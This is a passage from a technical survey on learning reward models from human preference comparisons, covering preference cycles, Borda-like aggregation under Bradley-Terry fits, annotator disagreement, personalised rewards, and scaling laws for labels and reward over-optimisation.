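$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0,$$

whatever the rewards are. If the labels cover the three pairs equally, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its excess log-loss is 0.057 and the squared error of its gaps is 0.48, however many labels we collect.

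When some pairs are compared more often than others, the fitted reward depends on which pairs the developer chose, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If nobody compares A with C, the fit puts A first and C last, and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. If the missing pair is A and B instead, the fit puts B first, and if it is B and C, the fit puts C first.

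Real cycles are probably weaker than this one, because individual annotators are noisy too. If each group's neighboring rewards are 1 apart and its members choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, each response beats the next with probability 0.53 instead of 0.67. If the rewards are 3 apart, the probability is 0.64.

### Disagreement without a cycle

A reward function can fit the labels even when annotators disagree. If half the annotators prefer one response and half prefer the other, equal rewards predict the split perfectly. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that some reward puts every pair in the order that the majority prefers if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter because it requires the log-odds to add up to zero around every triple. When they don't,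 the fit can get the majority's order wrong even if there is no cycle.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But a Bradley-Terry model fit to equal numbers of labels on each pair gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's, and predicts that A beats B 42% of the time instead of 60%. B comes out ahead because such a fit orders responses by the sum of their win rates, which is 1.4 for B (40% against A and 100% against C) and 1.2 for A (60% against each of the others).

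Ordering by total wins is the Borda rule from voting theory, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes standard RLHF as equivalent to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the rule's known drawbacks. The rule can pass over a response that beats every other one head to head, and adding near-copies of a response can change the winner. Both happen here. C is a slightly worse version of B, and without the comparisons involving C, the fit would put A first.

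Putting B first is defensible, because nobody ranks B last and 40% rank A last. But developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model to pooled labels usually have not decided to use the Borda rule.

### Embedding loss and agreement cost

A reward model sees only embeddings, so it has to give the same score to any two responses with the same embedding. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate the error that this causes from the error due to inconsistent preferences. Let $\bar p$ be the probability, averaged over annotators, that the first response in a pair wins. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs with the same two embeddings, and let $q$ be the probability that the reward model predicts. The excess log-loss is then exactly

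$$\underbrace{E\left[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\right]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{E\left[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, q)\right]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the extra log-loss from predicting $q$ when the true probability is $p$. The embedding loss comes from merging pairs that people treat differently. The agreement cost is what remains because the merged probabilities don't fit the reward. The split is exact because the model makes the same prediction for every pair with the same embeddings, so only their average affects how well that prediction does.

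In the three-group example, an embedding that distinguishes all three responses has no embedding loss, but the agreement cost is at least 0.057. If the embedding instead gives A and C the same value, B's average win rate against the merged pair is one half, because B loses to A two times in three and beats C two times in three. This removes the cycle, so the agreement cost can be zero, but the embedding loss rises to 0.057.

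A richer embedding that keeps all the old distinctions never has a higher embedding loss, but it can have a higher agreement cost, because responses that used to be merged may form cycles once they are separated. Dong and colleagues bound this cost from below. For each triple of responses, they square the sum of the log-odds around it and multiply the result by the smallest $p(1-p)$ among its three pairs. For rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than $\tilde p$, the agreement cost is at least 1/18 of the average of this quantity. They prove that a lower bound on the frequency of cycles rises with a richer embedding, but not that the agreement cost always does.

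Richer embeddings keep every reward that was available before, because a score head can ignore the extra distinctions. With unlimited labels and exact training, the lowest possible total can't increase, since the agreement cost rises by at most as much as the embedding loss falls. A higher agreement cost alone is therefore not a reason for developers to use poorer embeddings.

Dong and colleagues tested the decomposition on synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). The synthetic annotators shared a ranking but also had cyclic differences in taste. For the real datasets, the embeddings came from pretrained sentence encoders. As the embedding dimension grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all four datasets. The paper plots these results but gives no loss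 values.

The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. The best possible total can't rise as the dimension grows, so the increase beyond that point probably comes from how the rewards were obtained. Gradient descent fitted the scores and may have stopped early. In the tests based on Direct Preference Optimization, where the reward comes from a trained language model, that model stayed fixed and its rewards were only averaged within groups of merged responses.

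They also ran ten rounds on synthetic data, alternating between fitting the reward and shifting the responses toward higher-scoring ones. The total excess loss rose over the rounds, so training the embedding and the reward together doesn't automatically find a good balance.

### When comparison data fit the Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues give an exact condition. For a given prompt, let $w(y,y')$ be the share of labels in which response $y$ beats response $y'$. The Bradley-Terry model can represent the preferences if and only if every prompt has a positive function $h$ with

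$$\frac{w(y,y')}{w(y',y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every compared pair. The reward is then $\log h$. In the three-group example, the ratio on the left is 2 for each pair in the cycle, so the three ratios multiply to 8. On the right they always multiply to 1.

The condition holds whenever the winner and loser are drawn independently given the prompt, as in best-of-N data with a separately drawn loser. A developer can also get such pairs by taking winners from a strong language model and losers from a weak one. These pairs fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly even though no person compared the responses, so a good fit is not evidence that people share a reward. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may fail when someone writes the winning response by editing the losing one, because the two are then strongly dependent.

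If no single reward function fits the true preferences, the fitted model converges to their projection, the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence from them, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on two simulated sets of preferences that had the same projection. Only one set followed the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the average error in the predicted probabilities.

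| Comparisons | Bradley-Terry preferences | Other preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 32,768 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The typical distance between the fitted reward and the projection fell from about 0.25 to 0.10 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. The fitted reward therefore got at least as close to the projection when trained on the non-Bradley-Terry preferences, but that projection was the wrong target.

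### Two error floors with different remedies

An error floor also remains when a true reward exists but isn't additive, because an additive model is too simple to represent it. Adding interactions, choosing better coordinates or using a network can remove this floor, but these changes require more labels. None of them helps with a cycle, because the log-odds around a triple add up to zero under every reward function.

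The two floors can occur together. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits the log-odds for all pairs into two orthogonal parts, one made up of reward differences and the other cyclic, so the squared errors add if the labels cover all pairs equally. Assuming additivity when the reward is accuracy times relevance leaves a squared error of about 0.014 in the gaps. The cycle from three groups leaves about 0.012 when rewards are 1 apart and 0.31 when they are 3 apart.

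A developer could find out which floor matters more by comparing three models on fresh labels: an additive reward, a flexible reward, and a model that predicts the winner from both responses without a reward. If the flexible reward beats the additive one, the additive reward is missing interactions. If the model without a reward beats the flexible reward, probably no single reward function fits the preferences.

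Some datasets cannot directly show that no single reward function fits the labels. When each response appears in only one comparison, the comparison graph has no loops, so giving each response its own score could match any set of preference probabilities. Inconsistency can then appear only through responses with similar embeddings. A direct test needs at least three responses to the same prompt, with several people labeling every pair.

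### How much do annotators disagree?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Both figures exclude pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. On 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

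They then looked for the causes in a sample of 50 such pairs from each dataset. The level of detail contributed to 38% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreements come from differing tastes or vague prompts rather than annotators' mistakes.

Labels also vary with annotators' backgrounds. Jha (2026) compared the crowdworkers and experts who labelled MultiPref in *Whose Gold?*. Of the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs.

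If all annotators shared one reward and differed only by Bradley-Terry noise, they should disagree mostly on pairs of responses with similar rewards. Jha sorted the pairs by the quality gap between the two language models that wrote the responses. The crowdworkers' majority label differed from the experts' on about half the pairs, whether the gap was small, medium or large. This is evidence against a single shared reward, but it isn't strong, because the better model sometimes writes the worse response.

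People also give different answers when they repeat a comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Someone who picks their favourite with probability 0.8 each time would repeat the choice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two people with identical tastes and this much noise would disagree on 32% of pairs, so a high rate of disagreement doesn't prove that people have different values.

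### Are there cycles in practice?

Evidence of cycles is much weaker. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two panels of five professional designers to compare images from four AI models. No individual designer's choices formed a cycle in the released data. When the researchers pooled each panel's rankings, cycles were no more common than random rankings would produce (21.1% of prompts). This suggests noise around a shared order rather than camps with opposing tastes, but the study covers images, and tastes in text may differ more.

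*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports cycles in 5–9% of evaluations by AI judges and attributes them mainly to random error.

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, for any panel of at least three labellers, a Condorcet cycle is almost certain to exist among many responses. In their model, all labellers share one set of utilities and rank responses by the repeated choices of the Plackett-Luce model, so one Bradley-Terry reward fits the whole population perfectly. The cycles come from taking majority votes in a small panel. With three labellers and equal utilities, 1 in 18 triples forms a cycle by chance, or about 9,000 of the 161,700 triples among 100 responses. The theorem gives good reason not to treat a small panel's majority as the truth, but it doesn't show that cycles in the population are common or strong.

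### Separate rewards for separate people

The most direct remedy is to fit a separate reward for each group of annotators. This removes the cycle in the three-group example. But each reward is fitted only to its own group's labels, so ten groups of equal size need ten times as many labels in total for the same accuracy in each. Fitting an additive reward with 10 relevant coordinates out of 4,096 to a squared error of 0.01 takes about 60,000 labels, allowing for noise in the comparisons. Anthropic's 170,000 labels would be enough for two such groups.

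Whether to fit a separate reward to each group depends on how much the groups differ. For an additive reward in ten properties, with $\beta = 2$ and constants of one, dividing 10,000 labels between two equal groups raises the squared sampling error from 0.006 to 0.011. Splitting is worthwhile if a pooled reward would typically get each group's reward gaps wrong by more than 0.07. With 4,096 coordinates and 170,000 labels, splitting raises the error from 0.27 to 0.47, and the threshold is about 0.45, enough to change a response's chance of winning from 50% to 61%.

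Each person needs to provide fewer labels if everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same known features, because those labels are then needed only to estimate that person's weights. Reaching a squared error of 0.01 still takes about 20,000 comparisons per person with 50 features. With five features it takes about 2,000, or 33 hours of work at one comparison a minute. Personalised rewards are therefore practical only if people's tastes differ in very few ways, or if a rough estimate is good enough.

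Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, add that separate reward models need groups defined in advance, and new labels whenever a new kind of person appears. They study a network that infers a person's reward from examples of that person's choices, without retraining. They prove that a one-layer version remains biased for some new people, even with unlimited examples, if the examples record only which option the person chose. In their analysis, adding response times removes this bias.

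The proof of the failure depends on the network used, although the paper describes the failure as a basic limit of yes-or-no labels. The network averages the feature differences, each signed according to which option won, and applies one fixed linear map to the result. The average is a nonlinear function of the person's weights, and no single linear map can invert it for everyone. Ordinary logistic regression on the same labels would recover the weights if the feature differences vary in every direction, so the labels do contain the information.

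Splitting also requires knowing who gave each label, and Jha notes that the published HelpSteer2 has only combined scores without annotator identities. If everyone must receive the same response, as in a public document, the developer still has to combine the separate rewards.

### Models without a scalar reward

Another remedy is to predict the winner directly from both responses. This can represent any cycle, but the function now has $2d$ inputs. For ten coordinates, $\beta = 2$ and a squared error of 0.01, the label count rises from $10^7$ back to $10^{12}$. Ranking is also slower, because 16 responses require evaluating 120 pairs instead of computing 16 scores.

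*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a less demanding alternative, the General Preference Model. It represents each response as a vector with few coordinates and sets the log-odds that a response with vector $v$ beats one with vector $v'$ to $v^\top W v'$, where $W^\top = -W$, so swapping the responses flips the sign. With two coordinates and vectors of length one, the log-odds are proportional to the sine of the angle between the vectors. If we place A, B and C evenly around a circle and multiply the sine by 0.8, each response beats the next with probability 2/3, as in the three-group example.

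This design should avoid most of the $2d$-input problem. Each coordinate of $v$ is a function of one response, and the final formula is perfectly smooth, so the theory of compositional functions suggests an exponent that depends on $d$ rather than $2d$. The constant increases because the model must learn one function for each coordinate of $v$ instead of a single function. This is an extrapolation, since nobody seems to have proved a rate for these models with preference labels.

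Huang and colleagues prove that a General Preference Model of fixed size can't represent every cycle together with a response that beats every member of the cycle. They therefore add an ordinary reward difference to the cyclic term. On RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, the combined model improved on the Bradley-Terry and General Preference models by 1.23% when built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it. The gain may be small because cycles are a minor part of real preferences, or because the benchmark contains few of them.

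A model that represents cycles doesn't determine which response to give, but one option is to randomise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) discusses maximal lotteries, which assign each response a probability so that no alternative beats the mixture on average. In the three-group example, each response gets probability 1/3, and the mixture wins half its comparisons with any fixed response. Always giving A would lose to C two times in three. If one response beats every other, the lottery gives it probability 1.

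### Keeping the best single reward

A developer can also accept the error floor, which is reasonable when other errors are much larger. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, the sampling error is more than 20 times the error from the cycle produced by groups with rewards 1 apart, so removing the cycle would hardly improve the model. The floor would matter if the model were otherwise accurate, or if the groups' rewards were 3 apart.

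When no single reward function fits the labels, the choice of which pairs to compare partly determines which response ranks highest, so it needs more care than it would if a true reward existed. Comparing all pairs of candidates equally often at least gives the same outcome as a known voting rule.

A single reward also tends not to show how divided people are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that the models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where annotators agreed. This was true even when the models were trained on every annotator's label instead of only the majority's, which in principle should have moved the reward gaps on divided pairs toward zero.

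Their alternative predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, whose spread represents differences between people. It was better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. Its probability of ranking a random divided pair as more contentious than a random agreed one was 0.16 higher. The method uses individual labels but avoids the main drawback of personalised rewards, which is that they divide the labels among groups. It can identify prompts where a clarifying question would be better than a confident answer, but not which people prefer which response.

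## Experiments in which the true reward is known

A developer with human labels can check how well a reward model predicts people's choices, but not how far its scores are from the true reward, which is unknown for real prompts. To measure that error, researchers choose a reward function themselves, use it to generate preference labels, and train a reward model on the labels alone. They can then compute the

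model's squared error and regret directly, using the function they chose as the true reward.

The planted reward can be a formula or a large existing reward model, usually called a gold reward model. A formula has a known smoothness and interaction order, so researchers can compare the results with a predicted exponent. A gold reward model is more realistic because it scores real text and was trained on human judgements, but nobody knows how smooth it is or how many properties it combines.

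### A reward given by a formula

Luo and colleagues ran simulations alongside their theorem. A prompt is a random point $x$ in the ten-dimensional cube, and there are two possible responses. The first has the reward

$$r(x) = 2\sin\big(4\,(w_1\sin x_1 + w_2\sin x_2 + \dots + w_{10}\sin x_{10})\big),$$

with random weights $w_1, \dots, w_{10}$, and the second has the reward $-r(x)$. With typical weights, the outer sine goes through about two full waves across the cube. The labels follow either the Bradley-Terry or the Thurstone model, and each network learns from $2^{14}$, or 16,384, comparisons.

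The main test varied the network's size from 4 to 4,096 units per layer and from 3 to 13 layers, with 50 repetitions of each size. The smallest network had 64 weights and the largest about 20 million. Regret fell at first as the networks grew, then rose again as they became large enough to fit the noise. A wide range of sizes in between came close to the lowest regret, so a developer with a similar problem wouldn't need to know the smoothness $\beta$ to choose a network. Two other planted rewards, with more complicated waves in place of the outer sine, gave the same pattern.

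These results are weak evidence about the curse of dimensionality because the planted reward has an additive structure that avoids it. The reward depends on the prompt only through one weighted sum of one-variable functions, so even with $\beta = 2$ its error exponent is 4/5, compared with 2/7 without that structure. If the constants in both rates are one, the predicted squared error at 16,384 labels is 0.0004 instead of 0.06. Coverage also can't fail, because every label compares the same two responses.

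The number of labels also stayed the same throughout, so the simulations don't show how fast the error falls as labels are added. The closest they come to changing $n$ is a test in which some of the labels were close to coin tosses. If a share $m$ of the pairs is corrupted this way, a true winning probability of $p$ becomes $(1-m)p + m/2$ on average. The better response still wins more than half the time, so enough labels would still identify it. But for a nearly even pair, each label carries only $(1-m)^2$ as much information about the reward gap. With 80% of the pairs corrupted, the 16,384 labels carry about as much information as 655 clean ones. Regret rose, as we would expect with fewer labels, but the paper only plots these results, so we can't work out an exponent.

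### Gold reward models and over-optimisation

The best-known experiments with a gold reward model studied over-optimisation rather than the number of labels needed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels and then optimised against them, either by picking the best of $N$ responses or by reinforcement learning. Over-optimisation appeared as a gold reward that first rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising.

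To measure how far a policy has moved from the original one, they used the KL divergence between the two, $K$. Picking the best of $N$ responses gives $K = \log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 5.9 for $N = 1000$. The gain in gold reward was close to

$$a\sqrt{K} - bK,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $\sqrt{K} = a/(2b)$, and further optimisation makes the responses worse.

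Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 labels. Beyond that, more labels raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but $a$ and $b$ followed a simple formula only in the size of the reward model, not in $n$. A control experiment showed that the improvement came from the extra labels rather than extra training steps. One pass through four times as much data gave a substantial improvement, while four passes through the same data were no better than one.

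### More labels on language-model embeddings

In their 12,000 runs, Sun and colleagues came closer to the setting of their own theorem, because they kept the embedding fixed. They generated responses to prompts from two Anthropic datasets with six language models, and represented each response by its 2,048-coordinate Gemma-2B embedding. A gold reward model supplied the labels, with random errors that were more common when the two responses had similar gold rewards. They then trained small neural networks and boosted decision trees to learn a reward from the embeddings. To test each learned reward, they took the response it scored highest among 500 candidates and compared that response's gold reward with that of the language model's usual responses.

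In one set of runs with 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 labels, the Bradley-Terry networks did worse at every size than classifiers that predict separately whether each response is a winner, and they improved less consistently as labels were added. In runs with 40,000 labels and error rates from 5% to 38%, the Bradley-Terry networks did better than the classifiers only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

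The number of labels varied only by a factor of eight. Over that range, the squared error should fall by a factor of 5.3 if the exponent is 4/5, by a factor of 1.8 if it is 2/7, and by 0.4% for the hardest smooth function of 2,048 variables with $\beta = 2$. The visible improvement suggests that the gold reward is much easier to learn than the hardest function. We can't infer which of the faster rates applies, because the improvement was measured in the reward of the best of 500 responses, not in squared error.

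The choice of pairs sometimes mattered more than their number. When Sun and colleagues paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses to each prompt, 40,000 labels often failed to produce a useful reward model. Pairing responses to different prompts fixed this, but made little difference when each pair already consisted of the best and worst of the ten. A gold reward model supplied the labels, so these runs don't show whether people could label cross-prompt pairs equally well.

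### A square-root-logarithmic law

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the most direct study of how $n$ affects the result. It derives a limit on how much reward a developer can gain from $n$ labels, then tests the limit's shape with a gold reward model.

In their theoretical model, every response has its own reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random share $q$ of all responses suitable, and the policy has to choose among those. If the policy's KL divergence from the original one is at most $K$, its expected gain in true reward is at most

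$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qn)\}}.$$

The logarithm arises because the labels cover a limited number of responses. The $n$ comparisons involve at most $2n$ responses, and about $2qn$ of those suit a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the developer can do no better than pick the best of these $2qn$. On average, the largest of $k$ independent normal draws exceeds their mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$.

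The limit involving $K$ applies even to a developer who knows every reward. Responses with very high rewards are rare under the original policy, so a new policy can produce them often only if it moves far from the original. A divergence of $K$ allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which matches the first term in Gao and colleagues' formula.

Suppose 1% of responses suit each prompt, $\sigma = 1$, and there is no limit on how far the policy can move. The bound is then 2.3 for 600 labels and 4.2 for 300,000. Doubling the 600-label bound would take about 1.4 million labels.

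A simple procedure comes within a constant factor of this limit. It takes about $\sqrt{2n}$ responses, compares every pair once, and answers each prompt with the suitable response that won most often. When $K$ and $n$ are both large, its gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(q\sqrt{2n})\}}$, which is at most about a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ below the limit. This also holds for noisy Bradley-Terry labels. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let $K$ grow in proportion to $\log(qn)$. A smaller divergence would miss some of the possible gain, and a larger one would risk over-optimisation.

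A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as reward models on $n$ of these pairs, with $n$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, each reward model then picked the response it scored highest out of $N$, with $N$ up to 8,192. The researchers recorded the average gain in gold reward at the best $N$, in standard deviations. They fitted curves of the form $a + b f(n)$ to the results for ten values of $n$, using four functions $f$.

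The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in peak gain that each curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

| Learner and labels | $\sqrt{\log n}$ | $\log n$ | $\sqrt{n}$ | $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact labels, reweighted responses | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

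The noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. In the last row, the researchers gave high-scoring responses more weight instead of picking a single best one, which imitates RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Across all ten settings, $\sqrt{\log n}$ had an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99.

The evidence is overwhelming against $\sqrt{n}$ and $n$ but much weaker against $\log n$. For the smallest learner, $\log n$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log n}$ with noisy labels, and the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant in any of that learner's four settings. With exact labels, $\sqrt{\log n}$ fitted significantly better for both larger learners.

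### Does the logarithm contradict Stone?

In Stone's theorems, estimation error falls like a power of $n$. The gain here grows like the square root of a logarithm, which is compatible with those theorems.

A power law for the error doesn't imply that the gain grows like a power of $n$. Even a perfect reward model can only find the best of 8,192 responses, which is about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean if rewards are normally distributed. As the error shrinks, we would expect the gain to approach a ceiling, roughly like

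$$G - C\,n^{-a}.$$

Aouad and colleagues compared $\sqrt{\log n}$ with curves that grow without limit, but not with this one. As $a$ approaches zero, curves of this kind can come arbitrarily close to any straight line in $\log n$. The best of them must therefore fit at least as well as $\log n$, which has an $R^2$ of 0.990 in the first row of the table. Its extra adjustable parameter gives it an unfair advantage, but ten points are too few to rule it out.

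The data also span less than three orders of magnitude in $n$, and a slow power law looks logarithmic over such a short range. We can check this by fitting $\sqrt{\log n}$ to exact curves of the form $G - Cn^{-a}$, sampled at ten values of $n$ spaced as in the experiment.

| True exponent $a$ | $R^2$ of the $\sqrt{\log n}$ fit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 |
| 2/7 | 0.96 |
| 2/5 | 0.93 |
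| 4/5 | 0.76 |

An $R^2$ of 0.99 therefore can't distinguish $\sqrt{\log n}$ from a power law with a small exponent. It is evidence against a fast approach to the ceiling, because at the additive rate of 4/5 the gain curve would have flattened much earlier.

Reward gained also differs from estimation error. Suppose the learned and true rewards are jointly normal and, once the learned reward is rescaled to fit the true reward best, the squared error is a fraction $E$ of the true reward's variance. The gain from picking the best of 8,192 responses is then about $3.8\sqrt{1-E}$. Cutting $E$ from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the gain from 2.7 to 3.7, but cutting it by another factor of ten, to 0.005, adds less than 0.1. Someone who measured only the gain would conclude that the extra labels had achieved almost nothing, even though they reduced the error by the same factor as before.

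In an experiment on creative writing, ranking reward models by accuracy on a fixed set of pairs gave a different order from ranking them by the reward gained in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge which of two stories is better, using labels from a larger gold judge. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold labels more often than judges that answered at once. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the judges that answered at once gave the higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings, according to the gold judge. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Either way, a rate for accuracy on fixed pairs need not carry over to the reward gained in training.

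The theory behind the logarithm also assumes the opposite of what Stone assumes. It gives every response an independent reward, so a label on one response is useless for scoring another, however similar. Stone's theorems are about how well a value can be estimated from nearby data points. The experiment tested the reward models on new prompts and new responses, so they could never pick a response that the gold model had labelled. Taken literally, the theory would then allow no gain. Aouad and colleagues treat $q$ as a rough measure of how well labels carry over between prompts, but the gain they observed must have come from similarities between responses, which their model leaves out. The good fit is an interesting regularity, but it doesn't confirm the explanation.

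For the same reason, $\log(1+2qn)$ isn't a limit for rewards with structure. If the reward were known to rise or fall steadily with a single coordinate, a few dozen labels would show which. The developer could then pick the best of any number of new responses, and only $K$ would limit the gain.

Each reward model was trained in a single pass through its data, in batches of 600 comparisons from two prompts. The smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts and allowed one update of the network's weights, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500 updates. This makes the curve harder to interpret, because part of the improvement may come from the extra updates or the greater variety of prompts. Repeated passes through the smaller datasets, as in the control by Gao and colleagues, would help separate these effects, but the paper reports no such test.

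### An experiment that could decide

Stone's interaction theory predicts that the exponent in the error rate depends on the interaction order $d^*$ and not on the number of coordinates. To test this for preference labels, we would need to vary both the number of labels $n$ and the interaction order of the true reward, then compare the slopes of error against $n$ on log-log axes. No published experiment seems to have done this, but close precedents exist in ordinary regression.

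Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, generated random target functions that were sums of terms, each depending on $t$ neighbouring coordinates. They learned these functions with kernel methods whose terms depend on $s$ coordinates. For the rough functions in their simulations, the squared error fell like $n^{-1/s}$ with the number of training examples $n$ whenever $s$ was at least $t$, whatever the total number of coordinates. Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as much data when $s = 3$ and 512 times as much when $s = 9$, which in most of their simulations meant all the coordinates. When $s$ was smaller than $t$, the error stopped falling because the learner couldn't represent the target function. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) presents the same result as evidence that local structure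 overcomes the curse of dimensionality.

In these simulations the slope depended on the learner's term size, not the function's, because kernel methods of this kind can't adapt when fewer coordinates matter. The theorems on deep networks suggest that networks can, at least if training finds the best fit. A good test would therefore include both kernel methods and deep networks.

Two other studies used functions computed by random networks as the known targets. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) varied the size of the dataset for functions of two to nine inputs. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) varied the size of the learner for functions that depended on 2 to 19 of 20 inputs. The inverse of the scaling exponent rose linearly with the number of inputs that mattered. A test of Stone's theory would look for this kind of pattern in $n$.

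For preferences, we could give each response 12 random coordinates and use true rewards that are sums of functions of 1, 2, 3, 4 or all 12 coordinates at a time. These functions should have smoothness of exactly $\beta = 2$, because a very smooth formula like the sine above could be learned faster than the theoretical rate. All the rewards should have the same variance, and most reward gaps between paired responses should be below 3, so that the labels are about equally informative for each reward. We would then generate between 1,000 and 1 million labels from the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the squared error that the theory predicts for the reward gaps on new pairs.

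| Interaction order $d^*$ | Exponent | Fall in squared error from 1,000 to 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/5 | 250-fold |
| 2 | 2/3 | 100-fold |
| 3 | 4/7 | 52-fold |
| 4 | 1/2 | 32-fold |
| 12 | 1/4 | 5.6-fold |

Slopes that matched the table, and stayed the same after we added 12 coordinates without changing $d^*$, would be strong evidence that Stone's principle holds for preference labels. If every reward gave the same slope, something other than the interaction order, perhaps the training, would be limiting the error. The experiment should also record the gain from picking the best of $N$ responses. If that gain followed $\sqrt{\log n}$ for every reward while the squared errors fell at different rates, Stone's rates and the logarithmic law would both be right.

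The labels would cost almost nothing, since a computer can generate them from a formula, but measuring the slopes would take some care. The predictions for orders 3 and 4 differ by a factor of only 1.6 over the whole range, so each setting needs many repetitions. The fit should exclude points where the squared error is close to the variance of the reward, because the model has barely started to learn there. Every network also needs enough updates to finish training, so that a small dataset doesn't look worse because training on it was short.

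A second stage could replace the random coordinates with embeddings of real responses. If the errors then fell faster than the table predicts, a likely reason would be that the embeddings vary in fewer directions than they have coordinates. We could also train on labels from a gold reward model, using the same embeddings, and find the planted reward with the most similar slope. That would give a first rough estimate of the interaction order of a reward learned from people.

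## Measurements on human preference data

In 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a formula for how a reward model's accuracy grows with the number of human labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on conversations in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses. With $P$ parameters and $D$ comparisons, a model predicted roughly this share of held-out choices:

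$$0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}.$$

The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. It is almost certainly natural, because elsewhere the same paper gives $\log 64$ as about 4.2 and $(\log 10)/400$ as about 1/174. Doubling the number of labels then adds $0.015 \times 0.69$, or about one percentage point. Going from 72% to 75% would take 7.4 times as many labels, or about 590,000. If the logarithm were base 10, doubling would add less than half a percentage point, and going from 72% to 75% would take 8 million labels.

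Even 590,000 is an extrapolation, because the helpfulness data contained only about 96,000 comparisons. These comparisons weren't independent, since a typical conversation supplied four of them. The accuracies come from a single pass through the data, so the later points reflect more training steps as well as more labels. $D$ also excludes the comparisons that the researchers built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia for an earlier stage of training.

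The formula also doesn't fit other data. When Bai and colleagues trained models on comparisons of summaries from another project, the results changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and no simple formula fitted the results.

### Fifteen million forum votes

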